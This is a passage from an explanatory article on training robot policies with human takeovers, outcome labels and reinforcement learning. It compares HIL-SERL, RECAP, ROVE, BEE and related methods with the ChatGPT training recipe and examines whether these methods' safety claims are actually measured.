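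The reward model also worked for training. A pretrained policy that succeeded 20 per cent of the time on one task reached 85 per cent after at most 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward, an earlier reward model, it reached 55 per cent. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70 per cent with the newer model and 20 per cent with RoboReward. Each figure is based on 20 trials. A person still had to put the objects back after every attempt.

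Robometer therefore still trains on comparisons, but without having a person make them. People contribute the recordings and their knowledge of which attempts failed.

### Taking the controls

Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger, short for "human-gated DAgger", in 2018. It spares the expert from having to label moves while the learned policy steers, an awkward task that DAgger requires. The robot works by itself until the expert sees trouble and decides to take the controls. The policy then learns to copy the expert's recorded actions along with the original demonstrations. This provides examples of situations the policy handles badly, but because the policy only copies, it has no way of becoming faster or more precise than the expert.

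Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, kept the takeovers and replaced the copying with reinforcement learning. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains a separate policy for each task on the physical robot:

1. Success detector. An operator steers the robot through the task about ten times, which takes around five minutes and yields some 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of anything else. A small network learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The reward is 1 when this network detects success and 0 otherwise.
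2. Demonstrations. The operator records 20 to 30 successful attempts.
3. Practice with live corrections. The robot tries the task while a person holds a 3D mouse, ready to take over if it gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from.
4. Two data buffers. One holds the demonstrations and the corrections. The other holds everything from practice, corrections included. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer, so a few dozen human examples keep their influence as practice accumulates.

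A network called Q learns to predict the total reward that will follow an action a in state s. Training moves its prediction towards

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's next action. The policy then shifts towards actions with high predictions. Since γ is below 1, finishing sooner pays more. With γ at 0.99, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.61 and one 100 steps away only 0.37. The policy can therefore learn to work faster than the person who demonstrated the task.

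Corrections can distort these predictions. If the operator keeps rescuing the robot and finishing the task, the bad positions the robot got itself into appear to lead to success, and Q becomes too high. Luo and colleagues advise short, specific corrections, with time between them for the robot to explore on its own.

They trained policies for 12 tasks, including fitting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took between one and 2.5 hours for nearly all the tasks, but six hours for threading a timing belt over two pulleys. Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Policies that copied people succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average, and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for the others. For ten of the tasks, the copying policies were trained using HG-DAgger, with the same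 number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would be high for a production line.

The gap varied widely between tasks. Copying succeeded 95 per cent of the time at pressing a cable into a clip, but only 29 per cent at inserting the memory card. Luo and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed on three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded every time at flipping an object in a pan, 48 per cent of the time at inserting the memory card, and never at fitting a car dashboard with two arms. Live corrections seem to matter most in tasks where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it touches.

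### HIL-SERL in other people's laboratories

In 2026, three groups compared their own methods with HIL-SERL, which mostly did far worse than it had in 2024. *OHP-RL* tested it on pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. *ReF-HIL*, by a team unconnected with the first Luo's (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used five tasks, including plugging in a power cable and unscrewing a bottle cap. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used two, hanging up a bag of snacks and placing a bowl on a plate in a simulator. The table gives average success rates.

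| Test | Tasks | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | The group's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL's original test, 2024 | 12 | 49.7% (plain copying on two tasks) | 100% | – |
| *OHP-RL* | 3 | 34% | 50% | 79% |
| *ReF-HIL* | 5 | 42% | 5% | 96% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | not tested | 0% | 88% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute their result to the limited number of training attempts. Their tasks last roughly a minute, and HIL-SERL had to learn from scratch in 45 attempts at one task and 90 at the other, while their own method started from a pretrained model. The operator ended up controlling the robot more than 90 per cent of the time. The HIL-SERL team had itself doubted whether the system would extend to much longer tasks.

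The *ReF-HIL* result is harder to dismiss. Several of its tasks resemble the original ones, all methods started with the same 20 demonstrations, and copying beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, the reverse of the 2024 result. One possible reason is that researchers know how to tune their own method and when to step in while it learns, but have less practice with other people's methods. This also applies to the 2024 comparison with HG-DAgger. HIL-SERL can therefore succeed on every trial after two hours with the right task, budget and operator, but a new user should not expect this.

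### RECAP: telling the policy which actions helped

HIL-SERL starts from scratch on every task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead wanted a large pretrained model to improve through practice. Its method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), came out in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems the following July.

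The underlying vision-language-action model has learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For a particular task, such as making espresso, training goes as follows:

1. The model learns from demonstrations of that task.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
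3. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how much time remains until success. Every step costs one point, and failure costs a large number of points.
4. A program uses these predictions to label each action in the data as positive or negative.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its instruction.

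When the robot is in use, its instruction always contains "Advantage: positive". Researchers can repeat steps 2 to 5, retraining from the original pretrained model each round so that errors don't build up.

The label in step 4 comes from the advantage over a short stretch of N steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here o is what the robot observes and V is the value function's prediction. Suppose the value function predicts 600 more steps when the robot reaches for the coffee cup, so V is −600. Fifty steps later (one second for this robot), it predicts 500. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot had nudged the cup away and V had fallen to −640, the advantage would be −90. The program labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, so "positive" doesn't mean exactly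 "better than average". Human corrections always count as positive.

A small example shows why labels improve a policy that learns only by imitation. Suppose the robot grips a shirt collar firmly in 30 per cent of attempts and loosely in 70 per cent. Firm grips get a positive label 80 per cent of the time and loose ones 20 per cent. Firm grips then make up 24 of every 38 positive examples, or 63 per cent. A policy that has learned what positive examples look like will therefore grip firmly about twice as often as before.

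Amin and colleagues chose this approach partly because PPO, the algorithm used to train ChatGPT, requires calculating how probable each action was. Their model produces movements by gradually refining random noise, which makes that probability hard to calculate. They tried a version of PPO on folding T-shirts and shorts, and it performed far worse than RECAP. But it was trained on data collected with RECAP, and PPO works best on new attempts by the policy being trained, so the test doesn't show how well PPO would do with data collected by its own policy.

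### What RECAP achieved

The main measure was throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. For making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Success rates reached about 90 per cent or higher on every task except varied laundry.

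For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without corrections. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Throughput rose by 50 per cent, so outcome labels were enough to improve a policy that was already good. For box assembly, each round used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which an operator stepped in. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

In another test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up, and the researchers laid it out in a way that often made the original policy fail. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, raised the success rate to 97 per cent.

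Physical Intelligence also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours without a break, had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and used the box-assembly policy for real packaging in a factory. These runs show that the robots could keep working outside a short laboratory test, but the evidence that practice helped comes from the throughput comparisons.

### How this compares with the ChatGPT recipe

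| Step | ChatGPT | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A pretrained language model | A pretrained vision-language-action model |
| Demonstrations | Conversations written by people | Attempts steered by people |
| Human judgement | Ranking several answers to one prompt | Marking each attempt as a success or failure |
| Corrections during an attempt | None | An operator can take over |
| Reward | A reward model's prediction of human preference | The outcome that people recorded |
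| Policy training | PPO on new answers | Imitation of all data so far, with positive and negative labels |
| Limit on drift | KL penalty | A fresh start from the pretrained model each round |

The stages come in the same order: pretraining, demonstrations, then practice with feedback. The main difference is that RECAP has no reward model. People judge the very attempts that the policy learns from, so the policy can't drift into behaviour outside a reward model's training data, as the Pong player did in 2017. The value function can still misjudge individual moments, but people's judgments of every attempt correct it. However, somebody has to watch or review hundreds of attempts in each round. A general reward model such as Robometer could do this instead, but there would again be a risk that the policy exploits the model's errors.

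### When the correction is itself a mistake

RECAP labels every correction as positive, on the assumption that experts always give good corrections. Amin and colleagues admit that this assumption is idealised. Experts interrupt the robot when they take over, even experts are inconsistent, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

This assumption does not hold for a humanoid robot. The operator wears a headset and a motion-capture suit, cannot feel what the robot touches, and has to match the robot's posture before taking control. *ROVE* divides each rescued attempt into three stages: the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery. During adaptation, even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or carry on from a position close to failure. When the researchers trained a policy with HG-DAgger, which copies these actions along with the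 recovery, it also became hesitant and did worse than the policy it had started from.

ROVE's solution is to let a value function decide which parts of a correction deserve copying. It places the penalty for failure at the end of the adaptation period, so that the fumbling counts as part of the failure. It also trains the value function to be optimistic. If V̂ is the outcome that the data suggest and V the current prediction, the loss is

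$$\bigl|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V\}\bigr|\,(\hat V - V)^2$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 when it is too low. With τ at 0.5, V approaches the average outcome. With τ at 0.9, the loss weights predictions that are too low nine times as heavily as those that are too high. Suppose half of the recoveries from some position end at −100 and half at −500. The average is −300, but with τ at 0.9 the prediction is −140, close to what a good recovery achieves. A clumsy correction then compares poorly with the prediction, and the policy is trained on it with a negative label.

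Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent for putting bread in a toaster. With all else equal, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered whiteboard success from 65 to 50 per cent, or three fewer successes in 20 trials.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the fault joint by joint. In corrections to a robot arm plugging in a phone charger, the most variable joint varied about three times as much as the most consistent one. The operator evidently cared about the position of some joints and hardly at all about others. Their method, BEE, trains a network to predict both the average correction for each joint and its spread σ. It then limits how far the policy may move from the predicted correction:

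$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where a_j is the policy's action for joint j, â_j the predicted human correction and D the number of values in the action. A joint with three times the spread gets one-ninth of the weight. The policy stays close to the operator where the operator was consistent, and reinforcement learning is free to improve the rest.

BEE raised the average success rate over four tasks from the pretrained policy's 38.8 per cent to 91.2 per cent, but copying the corrections with DAgger reduced success at plugging in the charger from 90 to 63.3 per cent. The predicted spread is less reliable where there are few corrections. No one has yet tried the method with several operators, who may well disagree about which joints matter.

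*ReF-HIL* also uses human actions as a boundary. It learns which region of actions people tend to choose in a given situation and lets the policy look for the best action inside that region. After about 70 minutes, success at routing two cables was 90 per cent with the boundary alone and 45 per cent when the researchers also penalised the policy for differing from the human reference action inside the region. Each version was trained only once. On gear assembly, removing the boundary helped slightly, perhaps because small local adjustments needed no such guidance.

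### Corrections as comparisons

*OHP-RL* treats each takeover as a comparison and stores both the robot's rejected action and the person's correction. Training pulls the policy's action towards the correction and pushes it away from the rejected one, with a strength between 0 and 1 that varies with the situation. The program sets that strength by comparing its estimates of the reward from the person's action and from the policy's current action. The pull weakens as the policy catches up with the person.

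This makes the method more tolerant of rough corrections. In one test, the operator only moved the robot out of danger and no longer guided it towards the goal. The method's success rate at moving the sandbag fell from 68 to 52 per cent, while that of SiLRI, which relies more on imitation, fell from 66 to 30 per cent. The preferences were not enough by themselves. Without reinforcement learning on the task reward, success on the bell task fell from 100 to 34 per cent.

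Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, bring this idea to vision-language-action models. An operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the room, 1.5 seconds ahead, and can step in before the mistake happens. While the operator steers, the policy goes on making plans twice a second without carrying them out. Each rejected plan A⁻ forms a pair with the movement A⁺ that the robot made instead, and the loss for the pair is

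$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\bigr)$$

where ℓ is the policy's ordinary error when it tries to reproduce a movement. This closely resembles DPO, but without a frozen copy of the starting model. Continued training on the original demonstrations keeps the policy from drifting. With five corrected attempts per condition, a pretrained model averaged 76.9 per cent success, compared with 57.8 per cent for HG-DAgger.

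Stepping in early also changes what the robot learns. A correction that starts after a mistake begins with a recovery movement, and a policy trained on many such corrections may make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. Early corrections reduced these needless movements about tenfold.

### Why robots need interventions more than chatbots do

Unlike generating text, attempting a physical task is slow, can break things, and leaves a scene that somebody has to reset. If each of the 960 attempts in a round of box assembly had lasted the full ten minutes allowed, one robot would have needed 160 hours to complete the round.

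This makes it wasteful to let a robot fail and judge the result afterwards. A person who takes over rescues the attempt, avoids a reset, and shows the robot a part of the task it might never have reached by chance. Such help can matter a great deal when the only reward comes at the end, as it did for the HIL-SERL robot that never succeeded without it.

The person supervising a robot also has to act in time. The headset system gives its operator 1.5 seconds of warning, and most systems give none, whereas a person reviewing a chatbot's draft has no such deadline. People also have less need to take over from a chatbot, because it can try again from exactly the same starting point, while a robot can't return a half-folded shirt to its exact state before a mistake.

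In some robot tasks, a person can't take over partway through. The HIL-SERL team used demonstrations but no corrections for the Jenga task, because a person can't usefully correct the whip's motion once it has started.

### Safety claims and what researchers measured

Papers on robot training often describe human takeover as a safety measure, which is plausible because an operator can step in to prevent a collision. But researchers mostly measure success rates, speed and how often the operator steps in, rather than collisions or damage.

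As a physical safeguard for tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL uses a controller that limits how far each command can push the arm against an object, so even random exploration stays fairly gentle. Luo and colleagues report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and a video shows the assembled computer starting up. This is good evidence, but it covers only one motherboard. The main results do not include measurements of contact forces or near misses, or a comparison with training without the controller or the operator.

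*OHP-RL* presents its method as a way to explore more safely, and gives a persuasive example. Without preferences, the arm moved sideways close to the bell, which could tip it over, while with preferences it came down from above. However, the paper reports success, time and the share of steps under human control, none of which directly measures safety.

The share of training steps under human control is only a rough guide to safety. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the operator took over when the robot was about to fail beyond recovery, so fewer takeovers should mean fewer dangerous moments. BEE needed human control for 30.5 per cent of training steps on average, against 49.0 per cent for the rival method RLT. But the share depends on how long each rescue took as well as how often trouble arose, and operators also step in when a robot is merely stuck. It would also fall if a tired or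 overconfident operator stepped in less often, even though the robot would be no safer.

Failure rates have a similar weakness because they count accidents and timeouts together. RECAP's failures at making espresso include spilt coffee and a dropped filter holder, which are at least minor accidents. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. Halving the total number of failures could therefore leave the number of accidents unchanged.

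Liang and colleagues tested whether Robometer could detect failures such as drops and spills, which is close to a test of safety. On 100 recorded attempts, Robometer scored 0.81 and RoboReward 0.74 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. But 70 of the attempts were failures, so if F1 was calculated for detecting failures, an alarm that went off on every attempt would score about 0.82. A useful test would include mostly successful attempts, as in normal work, and measure whether the alarm comes early enough to stop the robot.

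The safeguards may still work. To show that they do, researchers would have to count harmful contacts, peak forces and broken parts per hour of practice, with and without each safeguard. Such figures are rare, perhaps because deliberately training a real robot without a safeguard is expensive and may be irresponsible.

### Will robots follow the language-model path?

Robot developers have already adopted much of the training process used for language models. They now pretrain one large model on many tasks, refine it with demonstrations and improve it with reinforcement learning. They have adapted DPO for robots, and *ROVE* lists several projects that apply PPO-style training to vision-language-action models in simulators, where it is easy to run many attempts. Robometer suggests that a general reward model can work on robots absent from its training data. If such models become reliable, they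 could replace the people who label outcomes, much as AI feedback replaced many raters of text.

Reinforcement learning is harder with robots than with language models, partly because of the demands of practice on real machines. A language model can produce thousands of answers at once, while robots need floor space, repairs and somebody to reset the scene. Amin and colleagues think that methods from language models are a good starting point, but that robots will need more research because feedback is slow and training takes many attempts. The gains have also been narrow so far. RECAP's best results come from versions of the model specialised for one task, and BEE fine-tunes its pretrained model separately for each task. InstructGPT, by contrast, improved at thousands of kinds of request in a single round of training.

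For most of the tasks described here, a camera can more or less confirm success, for example by checking whether a plug is in its socket. A success detector is therefore closer to the verifiable rewards used to train recent mathematics and programming models than to the human preferences used to train ChatGPT. On present evidence, robotics is likely to adopt pretraining and outcome checks from language models, keep letting people take control of the robot for as long as mistakes are expensive, and make less use of raters who choose between two attempts. Comparisons would become important again for the parts of a task that no detector can judge, such as how close a robot should come to a person or how gently it should hand over a cup.
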